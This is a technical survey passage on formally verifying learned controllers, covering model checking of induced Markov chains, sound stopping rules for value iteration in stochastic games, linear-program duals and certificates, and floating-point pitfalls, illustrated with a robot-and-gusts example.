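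Researchers have since applied the construction to many kinds of controller, mostly without an opponent. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) described each state in words, prompted a small language model for the next action and used that action to expand the chain. They fixed the random seeds so the same prompt always produced the same answer. Running the language models took nearly all the time. One model took more than four hours on the 17 states of Frozen Lake, a game about crossing slippery ice, and did not finish the stock market problem within the five-hour limit.

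Four of the five language models fell into the water with probability 0.96 or more, compared with 0.18 for a conventionally trained network. The fifth never fell in, but its chain had only four states. The goal is six moves from the start, so this controller never reaches it and would fail any reachability requirement.

*COOL-MC: Verifying and Explaining RL Policies for Multi-bridge Network Maintenance* (2026) examines a controller that plans repairs for three bridges over 20 years. The full model has 156,579 states and 51 million transitions, but the Markov chain induced by the controller has only 27,856 states and 227,468 transitions. Building and checking this chain took 51 seconds. Under the controller, a bridge fails with probability 0.035, although the best possible controller would avoid failure altogether. Replacing the exact condition of one bridge with three coarse grades hardly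 changed the result. This is encouraging, but the test covers only one fixed distortion of the observation, so it does not establish robustness to the worst one.

In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), language models wrote the weights of small networks directly, and COOL-MC checked the results. The share of correct decisions is a poor substitute for this check. One network for a taxi task chose an optimal action in 98.4 per cent of states but met a fuel-safety requirement with probability 0. Other networks were right in only 39 per cent of states and still completed both jobs with probability 1, because their errors were in states that didn't affect the outcome.

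For falsified observations, *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) computes the largest error in the observation model at which a controller still performs well enough. A larger permitted error can only help the opponent, so binary search can find this limit. The paper distinguishes an opponent that must choose one fixed distortion from one that can adapt its distortion to the history of the run.

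The models in these applications are all far smaller than the one with 1.8 million states that COOL-MC checked in 2022. More memory would help, but the number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of components, so better hardware can't keep up for long. *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)* (2026) presents a tool that scales much better than Storm on some models of this kind by storing the probabilities of all states in large numerical arrays. The tool handles chains over a limited number of steps, so it does not cover safety and reachability requirements without a deadline.

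Another approach is to drop unlikely branches during the construction and bound the resulting error, as *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) does for models that generate text. This is risky when there is an opponent, because a branch that seems negligible in the chain may be the one the opponent uses. For example, the undisturbed robot slips to the edge with probability 0.2, but a gust takes it there with probability 1.

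### When the model is wrong

The main objection to all these results is that they hold only for the model, and a small difference from it can matter. Gross checked six of the two-job taxi networks in a three-job model that differs only in when an episode ends. All six completed two jobs with probability 1, but two never completed the third.

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) verifies a controller that chooses doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. The controller achieved a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest that any controller can reach in the model. But the model groups patients into 716 states and takes its probabilities from about 17,000 records of treatment between 2001 and 2012. Gross also found that the controller relied mainly on the previous dose of fluids and much less on the patient's condition.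 He warns that the controller may not transfer to real clinics, and the designers of the benchmark advise against using it to guide treatment.

The model can include the uncertainty in its estimated transition probabilities. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) describes the usual method, which is to count how often each action in each state led to each successor and compute a confidence interval for every probability. If there are m unknown probabilities and each interval contains the true value with confidence 1 − δ/m, then all of them do with confidence at least 1 − δ. The controller's worst result over all models within the intervals is then, with the same confidence, a lower bound on its result in the real environment.

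This is sound but can require a lot of data. The sepsis model has 112,821 transitions. By Hoeffding's inequality, estimating all their probabilities to within one percentage point with a joint confidence of 99 per cent takes about 84,700 observations of each of the 25 treatments in each of the 716 states, or 1.5 billion in total. A tighter bound would require considerably fewer observations, but still more than 17,000 patient records could supply. With less data the intervals are wider, and as *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) points out, errors in individual probabilities can accumulate along a run.

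Data also cannot prove that a transition is impossible. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the upper end of the interval for its probability stays above zero no matter how many observations lack the transition. Taken literally, any state could then follow any other, and the state-by-state construction would no longer leave anything out. The common workaround is to assume a minimum probability for every transition that exists. If the minimum is 0.01, 459 observations without the transition rule it out with 99 per cent confidence, because 0.99⁴⁵⁹ is just under 0.01. The minimum has to come from knowledge of the machine.

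Even perfect intervals describe only the environment that produced the data. If treatment or equipment has changed since then, the guarantee no longer applies.

### Sampling runs instead of listing states

Statistical model checking avoids the size limit because it does not store the states. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) describes deep statistical model checking, a version by Gros and colleagues in which the trained network picks the actions during each run. They tried it on a simplified driving task in which a car must reach a goal without hitting a wall. The method treats the network as a black box but still needs an executable formal model.

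It answers the objection about the model only if the runs come from the real machine or from a simulator more detailed than an exact checker could handle. Testing on the real machine is often dangerous or slow, so the number of runs matters. The 26,492 runs calculated earlier for an error of one percentage point at 99 per cent confidence are enough whatever the true probability is. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)* (2024) recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval as a sound alternative. The number of runs it needs depends on the results and is highest when about half of the runs fail. If no run fails, 459 runs are enough to conclude with 99 per cent confidence that the probability of failure is below 0.01, by the same calculation as for the missing transition.

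Sampled runs contain only the disturbances that the tester put in, but a tester can combine sampling with exact checking. An exact check on a simplified model gives the worst-case probability and the opponent's move in each state, and the tester can replay those moves in a detailed simulator. If the machine then fails too often, the controller fails its requirement in that simulator as well. If it doesn't, a different opponent might still cause too many failures there.

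### Searching for failures

When the model is too large to check and random runs rarely fail, a search can direct testing towards failures. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) describes a genetic algorithm that does this. The algorithm runs the controller from a set of starting configurations, keeps those that give the lowest rewards, combines and slightly alters them, and repeats. A run counts as a failure if its reward falls below a threshold, such as two standard deviations below the average.

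Learning where failures are likely makes the search more efficient. According to the overview in *FairTest* (2026), the tool INDAGO learns from the configurations in which the controller failed during training and detects 50 per cent more failures than earlier methods. Another tool, PRT, halves the effort of finding a failure compared with random testing. *DreamTest* (2026) finds still more failures by predicting the outcome with a learned model of the environment. It also points out that, in earlier comparisons, a failure recorded during training may belong to an older version of the controller, and a search that starts from known failures may find them again. Its evaluation therefore reruns every configuration with the final controller and counts only new failures.

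Gross, Betten and Spieker add a shortcut for testing teams of controllers that share a reward. Two networks that predict very different rewards from the same starting state may follow incompatible plans, so the tester runs the controllers only from such states. In most of their experiments, this exposed more failures than random or genetic search alone, but it misses disagreements that arise later in a run.

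These searches vary the starting configuration, but finding a harmful opponent requires varying the disturbances. A single fall does not show a violation, because the robot is allowed to fall in up to 30 per cent of runs. The tester has to fix the pattern of gusts that the search found and repeat it in fresh runs, since the runs that led the search to this pattern are biased towards failure. With gusts at both c and e, the robot falls half the time, so 200 fresh runs would almost always show with 99 per cent confidence that the failure rate is above the limit, and therefore that the controller fails in the simulator. Runs with harmless patterns cannot prove that it passes, however many there are, because the search may have missed a worse pattern.

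## Value iteration and when it may stop

Given the induced MDP, a model checker must find the highest probability with which any opponent can make the robot fall. Value iteration computes this probability for runs of at most one step, then at most two, and so on, using the results of each round to compute the next. Azeem, Kretinsky and Weininger (2025), in *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games*, note that the leading model checkers use value iteration by default because it handles large models better than alternatives such as linear programs.

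### The update equations

Let F be the set of target states and xₙ(s) the estimate for state s after n rounds. At the start, x₀(s) is 1 for the states in F and 0 for all others. States in F keep the value 1. For every other state, each round computes

- xₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) · xₙ(s′) if s belongs to the player who wants to reach F;
- xₙ₊₁(s) = minₐ Σ T(s, a, s′) · xₙ(s′) if s belongs to the other player.

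The sum averages the old estimates of the next states s′, weighted by their probabilities. The maximum or minimum then selects the player's best action. In the induced MDP the opponent makes every choice, so only one line is needed, with the maximum if F contains the bad states and the minimum if F contains the goal states.

For the robot's falls, the equations are

x(c) = max(0.2 · x(e), x(e)) and x(e) = max(x(c), 0.5),

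where the first entry in each bracket is for no gust and the second for a gust. The pair (x(c), x(e)) goes from (0, 0) to (0, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.5) and then stays there. After one round only e has a positive estimate, because a fall from c takes at least two steps. The result agrees with the best of the four candidate opponents, the one that sends gusts at both places.

xₙ(s) is the probability of reaching F within n steps when both players play optimally for that deadline. Every run that reaches F does so after finitely many steps, and the estimates rise towards the value V(s). The values solve the update equations, so another round leaves them unchanged.

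The equations usually have more than one solution. For example, the robot's equations hold when x(c) = x(e) = m for any m from 0.5 to 1. The solution with m = 1 rests on circular reasoning, since a fall is certain from c only because it is certain from e, and certain from e only because it is certain from c. The value is the least solution. To see why, note that any solution y is at least x₀ in every state, and that raising the inputs of an update never lowers its outputs. Updating y gives y again and updating x₀ gives x₁, so y is also at least x₁. By the same argument, y is at least xₙ for every n, and therefore at least their limit.

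Safety needs no separate method, since the robot's lowest probability of not falling is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. One can also compute this number directly by starting with 0 for B and 1 for every other state, including G, and letting the opponent minimise. The pair then goes from (1, 1) to (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.5), which is the calculation for falling with every number subtracted from 1. Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Weininger (2023), in *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives*, point out that for safety the sequence approaches the value from above.

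The estimates for falling are lower bounds, so they can prove that a controller fails the safety requirement but not that it passes. After two rounds the robot's estimate at c is 0.5, so the true probability is at least 0.5, and 0.3 is enough to violate the requirement.

### Small changes and large errors

The usual rule was to stop once a round changed every estimate by less than a small tolerance. Suppose a machine stays in its current state with probability 0.999 and moves to the failure state B or to G with probability 0.0005 each. It eventually leaves, and B and G are equally likely, so it ends in B with probability 0.5. The first round changes the estimate from 0 to 0.0005. With a tolerance of 0.001, the program stops there and reports a failure probability of 0.0005 instead of 0.5.

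A smaller tolerance does not fix the problem. After n rounds the estimate is 0.5 · (1 − 0.999ⁿ), and the remaining error is 999 times the latest change. With a tolerance of one millionth, the program stops after 6,213 rounds and is still off by about 0.001. If the machine stays put with probability 0.999999, with the rest again split evenly, the program stops after the first round as before, even with this tolerance. States like this are likely in any model where little happens at most steps.

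Stopping early is also dangerous because the estimates start at zero and rise, so an early result makes failure look less likely than it is. Model checkers worked this way for years. *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) reports that, until a few years earlier, no stopping rule with a guarantee was known even for reachability. For games, the only guarantee available before 2018 required an exponential number of rounds, which Kelmendi and colleagues considered infeasible even for small games.

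### Bounds from both sides

The remedy is to compute a second sequence, of upper bounds, with the same update. It starts at 0 for states that cannot reach F, which a graph search can identify, and at 1 for all others. *Widest Path Games and Maximality Inheritance in Bounded Value Iteration* (Phalakarn, Tsai and Hasuo, 2025) explains that once the two bounds at the starting state are within 2ε of each other, their midpoint is within ε of the true value.

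For the machine that stays put with probability 0.999, the gap after n rounds is 0.999ⁿ, which falls below one millionth after 13,809 rounds. Comparing the probability with a threshold can be much quicker. The lower bound passes 0.3 after 916 rounds, and a safety check with p = 0.7 could stop there. But if the true probability is exactly 0.3, the bounds may approach it forever without settling the question, and one needs an exact method such as a linear program.

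For the robot, the upper bounds start at (1, 1) and never change. Each update takes the maximum of 0.2 and 1 at c and of 1 and 0.5 at e, so both bounds stay at 1. This happens because c and e form an end component, in which the opponent sends a gust at c and none at e, and each state's bound of 1 depends on the other's.

One repair is to collapse the end component into a single state. The merged state keeps only the actions that can leave the component, which are "no gust" at c and "gust" at e. The first leads to G with probability 0.8 and back to the merged state with probability 0.2. After one round, the merged state's upper bound is max(0.2 · 1, 0.5) = 0.5, which equals the lower bound. Merging is valid in an MDP because the single player can get from any state of an end component to any other with probability 1, so all the states have the same value.

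The program can instead keep the model unchanged and lower the upper bounds of c and e to the best exit, which is the highest upper bound among the actions that can leave the component, again 0.5. This step is safe because a run that stays in the component forever never reaches B. To make the robot fall, the opponent has to leave the component at some point, and it can't do better than the best exit.

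The reachability requirement has the same problem. The opponent minimises the probability of reaching G, and the upper bounds go from (1, 1) to (1, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.5), where they stay. The true value is 0, because gusts at c are enough to keep the robot from ever reaching G. The controller maximises this probability, but it has no choices left and therefore no exit. Kelmendi and colleagues count a missing exit as 0, so lowering the bounds gives the right answer immediately.

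Limiting the number of gusts removes the robot's cycle. Each gust moves play to a copy of the model with one fewer gust left, so the opponent can't keep play cycling forever, and the upper bounds converge without repair.

### Why games need more than collapsing

Once the controller is fixed, the adversary is the only player left, and collapsing end components is enough to check the controller. There are two players when the controller's choices are still open, for example when an engineer wants to know how far a trained controller falls short of the best possible one. Kelmendi and colleagues published the first practical stopping rule for this case in 2018. They explain the difficulty with a three-state end component, to which we can add a concrete setting and numbers.

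A robot stands at a junction j, and the opponent decides whether the robot goes to the left door l or the right door r. At either door, the controller can go through or return to the junction. The left door leads to the goal with probability 0.4 and the right door with probability 0.7; otherwise the robot is lost. The opponent always sends the robot left, so the value is 0.4 at j and at l. A robot that starts at r can go through, so the value there is 0.7.

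All three states belong to one end component, yet their values differ. Merging them would give each the value 0.7, because the merged state would keep both doors and the controller would choose the better one. The correct step is to merge j only with the state that has the worse door, which here is l. But which door is worse depends on values the program is still computing. In a larger model, the program also has only bounds on the chances behind each door, and these may not converge in finite time, so it may never determine that two doors are equally good.

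Kelmendi and colleagues therefore lower the upper bounds instead of merging, because a wrong merger changes the game permanently. They call this deflating. A lowered bound remains correct whichever end component the program picks. The controller has to leave the component to reach the goal, and the opponent can refuse to help, so no state in the component has a higher value than the controller's best exit.

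Deflating all three states together is correct but not enough. Their bounds fall to 0.7 and stay there, because the left door can still count on a return to the junction worth 0.7. The program has to find the smaller set {j, l}. In each round it takes four steps:

1. Update the lower and upper bounds with the usual equations.
2. At each of the opponent's states, ignore the actions whose lower bound is above that of the state itself, since the opponent seems to have something better.
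3. Find the largest end components in what remains.
4. In each of them, lower the upper bounds to the controller's best exit.

For the junction, this gives:

| Round | Lower bounds at j, l, r | Upper bounds at j, l, r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 1 | 0, 0.4, 0.7 | 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.4, 1 |
| 3 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.7 |

In round 1, both moves from the junction have lower bounds above the junction's own, which is still 0, so the program ignores both and no end component remains. In round 2, it ignores only the move to the right door. That leaves the end component {j, l}, whose best exit is 0.4. In round 3, the upper bound at the right door drops to 0.7, because returning to the junction is now worth only 0.4. Kelmendi and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to the value in every such game.

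They also show that the upper bound can get stuck on an end component when the controller's best exit is worth less than the opponent's, where the opponent prefers low values. Every number between the two then solves the equations on that component. In a two-state example from Křetínský and colleagues, the controller can leave one state for 0.1 and the opponent can leave the other for 0.8. If both states have the same value, anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8, neither player gains by leaving. If we swap the exits, so that the controller can leave for 0.8 and the opponent for 0.1, both leave at once and the equations have only one solution. An opponent's exit can thus prevent the problem. An MDP whose one player wants to reach F has no opponent, so the problem arises in every end component whose best exit is worth less than 1.

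### Other ways to find an upper bound

Searching for end components in every round can take a lot of computation. *Widest Paths and Global Propagation in Bounded Value Iteration for Stochastic Games* (2020) introduced a method that avoids this search. The method gives each action a width, which is the average of the current upper bounds of its possible next states. The width of a path is the width of its narrowest action, and the new upper bound of a state is the width of the widest path from that state to the target.

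For the robot, a gust at c has width 1, but a gust at e has width 0.5. Every path from c to B includes a gust at e, so the widest path has width 0.5, which is the correct value after one round. Going back and forth between c and e doesn't raise the value because it never reaches B. The 2020 version reduced a game to one player before looking for paths. Phalakarn and colleagues let both players choose, with one trying to widen the path and the other trying to narrow it. At the junction this gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.7 in a single round. In their experiments the method did particularly well on games with many end components.

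Another option is to guess an upper bound. The program iterates from below until the changes are small, adds a little to each estimate and applies one update. If no number rises, the guess is an upper bound, by the same argument that showed the value to be the least solution. For the machine that stays put with probability 0.999, the first estimate is 0.0005. A guess of 0.0015 rises to about 0.0020, so the program rejects it and continues. A guess of 0.501 falls slightly, so it is valid. *Optimistic and Topological Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2022) applies this idea to games and adds deflating to the update.

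Sound value iteration addresses slow convergence from below, which neither of the other methods does much about. It tracks two probabilities for each state: r, the probability of having reached the target within k steps, and t, the probability of still being undecided after k steps. In the best case for the undecided state with the highest value, every run still undecided after k steps would be back at that state and could try again. Its value would then be r + tr + t²r + … = r/(1 − t). The highest such ratio over all undecided states is therefore an upper bound on their values, and the lowest is a lower bound. For the machine that stays put, r = 0.0005 and t = 0.999 after one step, so the ratio is exactly 0.5. Azeem and colleagues give a similar example with a staying probability of 0.98, where ordinary two-sided iteration takes 682 rounds to reach a precision of one millionth and sound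 value iteration takes one.

The formula fails if t can be 1, as in the robot's cycle, so the original method did not allow end components. Azeem and colleagues extend the method to games and to models with end components. They present the extension as a complement to ordinary two-sided iteration and do not claim that their tool is faster than others.

### Exploring part of the model

With two bounds, a program can also leave most of a model unexplored. Unvisited states keep a lower bound of 0 and an upper bound of 1. If play reaches them with probability at most 0.001, they add at most 0.001 to the gap between the bounds at the initial state. The upper bound already gives these states the worst possible value, so the result doesn't depend on unlikely branches being harmless.

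Kelmendi and colleagues choose the states to visit by simulating runs. At each step, the player who wants to reach the target takes the action with the highest upper bound, the other player takes the one with the lowest lower bound, and the program draws the next state at random. A run ends at a final state or after a maximum number of steps. The program then updates the bounds of the states on the run, from last to first, and deflates the end components it has seen. It simulates more runs in this way until the gap between the bounds at the starting state is small enough. Despite the simulation, the result holds with certainty, unlike that of statistical model checking, because the program computes the bounds from the known transition probabilities.

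In the robot example, one simulated run is enough. At c the opponent chooses the gust because its upper bound is 1, while the alternative's is 0.2. At e it chooses to wait because waiting has an upper bound of 1, while the alternative's is 0.5. The run therefore alternates between c and e until it reaches the step limit. Updating the two states then raises their lower bounds to 0.5, and deflating lowers their upper bounds to 0.5.

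Kelmendi and colleagues compared both their methods with PRISM-games, the branch of the model checker PRISM that handles games. According to *Comparison of Algorithms for Simple Stochastic Games* (2020), PRISM-games offered only value iteration at the time and gave no guarantee on the error. The runs used one processor core and a precision of one millionth.

| Model | States | No guarantee (seconds) | Two-sided (seconds) | Two-sided with simulated runs (seconds) | States explored by the simulated runs |
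|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy management, first property | 62,245 | 8 | 8 | 17 | 767 |
| Energy management, second property | 62,245 | 4 | 4 | 29 | 407 |
| Sensor network | 1,240 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 1,212 |
| Cloud services, smaller | 8,842 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 1,302 |
| Cloud services, larger | 34,954 | 6 | 59 | 4 | 570 |

The guarantee adds no measurable time in the first three rows, where there are almost no components to deflate. The larger cloud model has 17,477, and deflating them took more than 80 per cent of the time. Simulated runs avoided nearly all of this work by visiting fewer than 2 per cent of the states. On the energy model they visited only about 1 per cent of the states but were slower, because a model of that size is quick to build and solve in full.

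The table covers only three small models, so it gives little evidence about games with millions of states. The results on MDPs matter more for checking a finished controller. Kelmendi and colleagues found that, on MDPs, the two-sided method took about as long in most cases as PRISM's method, which has no guarantee, so there is little reason to accept a result without an error bound.

### Totals, averages and the worst opponent's policy

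The number of gusts in a run is a total and the disturbance frequency is a long-run average, so neither is a probability of reaching a state. Křetínský and colleagues gave the first stopping rules for totals and long-run averages in turn-based games.

The new difficulty is finding the value of staying in an end component forever. This value is 0 for reaching a target and 1 for avoiding bad states, but for a long-run average it can be anything. If the opponent keeps the robot moving between c and e, every second step has a gust, so staying gives a gust frequency of 0.5. Křetínský and colleagues compute this staying value for each component that might cause trouble. They then lower the upper bound to the larger of the staying value and the value of the maximising player's best exit. Lower bounds can get stuck too, and the program raises them to the smaller of the staying value and the value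 of the minimising player's best exit.

They also describe a simpler method that relies on existing MDP software to handle end components. In each round, value iteration produces a policy for each player. Fixing the minimising player's policy and solving the remaining MDP gives an upper bound, because the maximising player can exploit any mistake in that policy. Fixing the maximising player's policy gives a lower bound in the same way. But every round requires solving two whole MDPs.

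Choosing a policy from the final values takes care when actions tie. At the robot's final values of (0.5, 0.5), sending a gust at e and waiting there are both worth 0.5. But an opponent that always waits at e, and sends gusts only at c, never makes the robot fall. Křetínský and colleagues keep the earlier choice unless another action becomes strictly better. In the first round a gust at e was worth 0.5 and waiting was worth 0, so the opponent chooses the gust and keeps it. Breaking the tie wrongly could make the worst opponent look harmless when a tester replays it in a detailed simulator.

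Some requirements concern what happens infinitely often, such as that a robot must return to its charger again and again. Phalakarn and Hasuo (2026), in *Value Iteration for Stochastic Parity Games*, gave the first two-sided value iteration for games with such requirements. The value in these games is generally neither the least nor the greatest solution of the equations, so each round also computes the states from which a player can win with certainty in a version of the game reduced according to the current bounds. Phalakarn and Hasuo prove that the method converges but report no running times.

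### Players who move at once

When both players choose at the same time, each update has to solve a small game like rock-paper-scissors at every state instead of taking a maximum or minimum over actions. The players may have to randomise. The iteration from below still converges, but a correct stopping rule took much longer to find. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability and Safety Games* (Grobelna, Křetínský and Weininger, 2025) reviews two earlier attempts. One, from 2009, could give upper bounds below the true value. The other, from *Stopping Criteria for Value and Strategy Iteration on Concurrent Stochastic Reachability Games* (Eisentraut, Křetínský and Rotar, 2019), can fail to converge if the game has end components.

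Grobelna and colleagues illustrate the problem with a player who wants to get home dry while an opponent holds a single snowball. The player hides or runs, and the opponent waits or throws:

| | Opponent throws | Opponent waits |
|---|---|---|
| Player runs | wet | home, wet or still there, each with probability 1/3 |
| Player hides | home | still there |

The lower bounds start at 0, 0.25 and 0.36 and rise towards 0.5. The upper bound stays at 1, because hiding leads either home or back to a state whose bound is 1. But a player who always hides never gets home if the opponent always waits. The player does best to run with a tiny probability ε in each round and hide otherwise. This gets the player home with a probability just under 0.5, and no policy achieves 0.5 exactly.

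Lowering the bound to the value of the best exit, as in turn-based games, doesn't work directly. Running with probability ε is a way of leaving, and its estimated value approaches 1 as ε shrinks. The best exit would then also have value 1, so the bound would not decrease. The rule of Eisentraut and colleagues defines leaving in terms of actions, and Grobelna and colleagues identify this as the reason it fails.

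The 2025 solution considers only the opponent's moves that trap a hiding player, here waiting, and the player's moves that can escape the trap, here running. This leaves one entry of the table, worth 1/3 + U/3, where U is the current upper bound. Starting from 1, the bound falls to 2/3, then to 5/9, and approaches 0.5. In a component with several states, the program lowers every state's bound to the value of the best exit, sets aside the states that have this exit, and repeats the procedure on the rest, since the opponent may be able to keep the player from reaching that exit.

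Grobelna and colleagues prove that the method is correct and converges, but leave an efficient implementation for future work. The method is needed only while the controller has yet to be chosen, since a fixed controller, even a randomised one, leaves an ordinary MDP. Meanwhile, a controller designer can let the opponent move second and use the turn-based method, though this gives a more pessimistic answer. In the snowball game, the value would drop from 0.5 to 0, because the opponent would throw whenever the player ran and wait whenever the player hid.

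## Linear programs for the worst failure probability

Value iteration approaches the worst failure probability round by round. A linear program (LP) instead defines it as the smallest number that satisfies a list of inequalities, and a general-purpose solver then finds that number. For a fixed controller, the program has one variable v(s) for each state s of the induced MDP:

- minimise v(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state,
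- subject to v(s) ≥ Σ T(s, a, s′) · v(s′) for every non-final state s and every move a of the opponent,
- with v(s) = 1 for bad states and v(s) = 0 for states from which the machine cannot reach a bad state.

The true v(s) is the value that the opponent's best move yields. This is a maximum over moves, which is not a linear expression, so the program instead requires v(s) to be at least the value of every move, with one linear inequality per move. Minimising then removes any excess.

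For the robot, with 1 for B and 0 for G, the inequalities are

1. v_c ≥ 0.2v_e (no gust at c)
2. v_c ≥ v_e (gust at c)
3. v_e ≥ v_c (no gust at e)
4. v_e ≥ 0.5 (gust at e)

The second and third constraints force v_c and v_e to be equal, and the fourth makes both at least 0.5. The smallest possible v_c is therefore 0.5, which matches the result of value iteration.

Any common value from 0.5 to 1 satisfies the inequalities, just as it satisfies the update equations. Minimising selects the true values. They satisfy the inequalities, so the minimum cannot be above them. The minimum also cannot be below them, because an update of value iteration cannot raise any numbers that satisfy the inequalities, so by the earlier argument for guessed upper bounds, such numbers are at least the true values.

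*The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms* (Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues, 2026) gives the more common version, which minimises the sum of all the variables. Minimising the sum makes every state's value correct, whereas minimising only v(s₀) can leave values too high in states that the system never reaches against the worst opponent.

For the reachability requirement, the opponent minimises the probability w of reaching G, so the inequalities and the objective are reversed. The program maximises w_c subject to w_c ≤ 0.8 + 0.2w_e, w_c ≤ w_e, w_e ≤ w_c and w_e ≤ 0.5. This gives 0.5 instead of the true value of 0, because the cycle between c and e allows any shared value from 0 to 0.5 and maximising picks the largest. The remedy is to search the graph first for states from which the opponent can prevent any visit to G, here c and e, and set their variables to 0.

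### Reading the attack from the dual program

Every linear program has a partner, called its dual, which looks for the best bound from the other side. To derive it for the robot, multiply the four inequalities by non-negative weights y₁ to y₄ and add them up:

(y₁ + y₂ − y₃) · v_c + (y₃ + y₄ − 0.2y₁ − y₂) · v_e ≥ 0.5y₄.

If the first bracket equals 1 and the second equals 0, the left side is just v_c, so 0.5y₄ is a lower bound on v_c. The dual looks for the largest such bound:

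- maximise 0.5y₄
- subject to y₁ + y₂ = 1 + y₃ and y₃ + y₄ = 0.2y₁ + y₂, with no weight negative.

A standard theorem guarantees that this largest lower bound equals the smallest v_c.

Each weight is the expected number of times the opponent uses a given move in a run. The first equation sets the expected number of times the robot leaves c to one, for its start there, plus the expected number of returns from e. The second sets the expected number of times it leaves e equal to the expected number of arrivals, which follow a fifth of the undisturbed moves at c and every gust there. The objective is the probability of falling, since each gust at e knocks the robot down half the time.

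Combining the two equations gives y₄ = 1 − 0.8y₁. The opponent should therefore never leave the robot undisturbed at c, and the maximum is 0.5. The simplest solution is y₂ = y₄ = 1 and y₁ = y₃ = 0, which means one gust at c and then one at e.

In general, the opponent chooses each move at a state with probability proportional to its weight. For example, the weights y₂ = 4, y₃ = 3 and y₄ = 1 are also optimal. With these weights, the opponent always sends a gust at c but only on a quarter of the visits to e. The robot falls just as often, but the opponent sends five gusts on average instead of two, which matters once we minimise the number of disturbances. Always waiting at e is harmless, but one could choose this policy by mistake when breaking ties between the final values. The dual excludes it because it would need infinite weights.

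Users rarely need to build the dual themselves. According to Hartmanns and colleagues, all the solvers they examined can handle either form, and the internal representation is almost the same.

### Certificates

Any numbers that satisfy the inequalities are upper bounds on the failure probabilities, however they were computed. They therefore serve as a certificate, a proof that someone else can check without trusting the solver. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann et al., 2025) develops certificates of this kind for all finite MDPs.

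Suppose the opponent can send only one gust. Someone claims that the robot falls with probability at most 0.2 from c and 0.6 from e while the gust is available, and with probability 0 once it has gone. The checker needs to compare four moves:

| State and move | Value after the move | Claimed bound |
|---|---|---|
| c, no gust | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.2 |
| c, gust | 0 | 0.2 |
| e, no gust | 0.2 | 0.6 |
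| e, gust | 0.5 | 0.6 |

No value exceeds its bound, and the zeros for the robot without further gusts are also consistent, so the claim is correct, and 0.2 is low enough for the safety requirement. The true probabilities are 0.1 and 0.5, so the bounds in a certificate don't have to be exact, but they must be consistent with each other. If we raise only the bound at e, from 0.6 to 1.1, the value for "no gust" at c becomes 0.22 and the check fails, even though 1.1 is still a valid upper bound at e.

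A lower bound, which would prove that a controller fails, requires more than this. With unlimited gusts, someone could wrongly claim that the robot falls with probability 1 from both c and e. A gust at c and waiting at e each seem to achieve this, but together they only keep the robot in the cycle. Chatterjee and colleagues therefore add a rank to each state, a whole number that bounds the length of some path to B using only moves that preserve the claimed value. If the claim is 1, c must rank above e and e above c, which is impossible. If the claim is 0.5, a gust at e also preserves the value, so e can have rank 1 and c rank 2. The certificate can also include the opponent's policy, which leaves a Markov chain to check.

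Proving that a controller meets a reachability requirement also needs ranks, because the certificate has to rule out opponents that only delay reaching G. Here every move of the opponent, not just one, must leave some chance of getting closer to G.

A certificate covers only the solution of the MDP. If the program that ran the neural network recorded a wrong action, the certificate would still be valid, but its bound would apply to a different controller.

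### Rounding errors and exact arithmetic

Most solvers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and accept a constraint that is violated by less than a small tolerance. Consider again the machine that stays put with probability 0.999999 and otherwise moves to B or G with equal probability. Its only constraint is

v ≥ 0.999999v + 0.0000005,

which requires v to be at least 0.5. But v = 0 misses the constraint by only half a millionth. A solver with a tolerance of one millionth, the default of the commercial solver Gurobi, could accept it and report that the machine never fails.

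Hartmanns and colleagues built a family of models that exposes this weakness. Two chains of n states lead away from the start, one towards the goal and one towards a dead end. At each state the player chooses between two actions. The first either moves one step along the chain or returns to the start, each with probability 1/2. The second leads to the goal or the dead end, each with probability 1/2. The best policy reaches the goal with probability 2/3, but for large enough n every floating-point LP solver they tried reported about 1/2. With default settings, Gurobi was correct only up to n = 18, so it failed on a model with 39 states. With the smallest tolerance it accepts, Gurobi was correct up to n = 28. They conclude that no tolerance guarantees a given precision for all models.

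Exact solvers avoid the problem by storing every number as a fraction, but the fractions can grow very long. It is usually faster to approximate the values and use exact arithmetic only to check them, which takes one pass over the transitions. For the machine above, an exact check rejects v = 0 immediately.

Rounding can also make a valid certificate fail by pushing a number slightly below what its inequality requires. Chatterjee and colleagues use two remedies in the model checker Storm. They round every intermediate result upwards when computing an upper bound, or they average each new estimate with the old one, which keeps a small margin but slows convergence. They proved the theory behind their certificates in the proof assistant Isabelle and generated a verified checker from it. The checks also uncovered bugs in their own additions to Storm.

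### When the controller can choose too

An engineer may also want to know the best result that any controller could guarantee. Recall the junction j, where the opponent picks the left door l (worth 0.4) or the right door r (worth 0.7) and the controller goes through or returns. The inequalities for the probability of success are

- v_l ≥ 0.4 and v_l ≥ v_j
- v_r ≥ 0.7 and v_r ≥ v_j
- v_j ≤ v_l and v_j ≤ v_r

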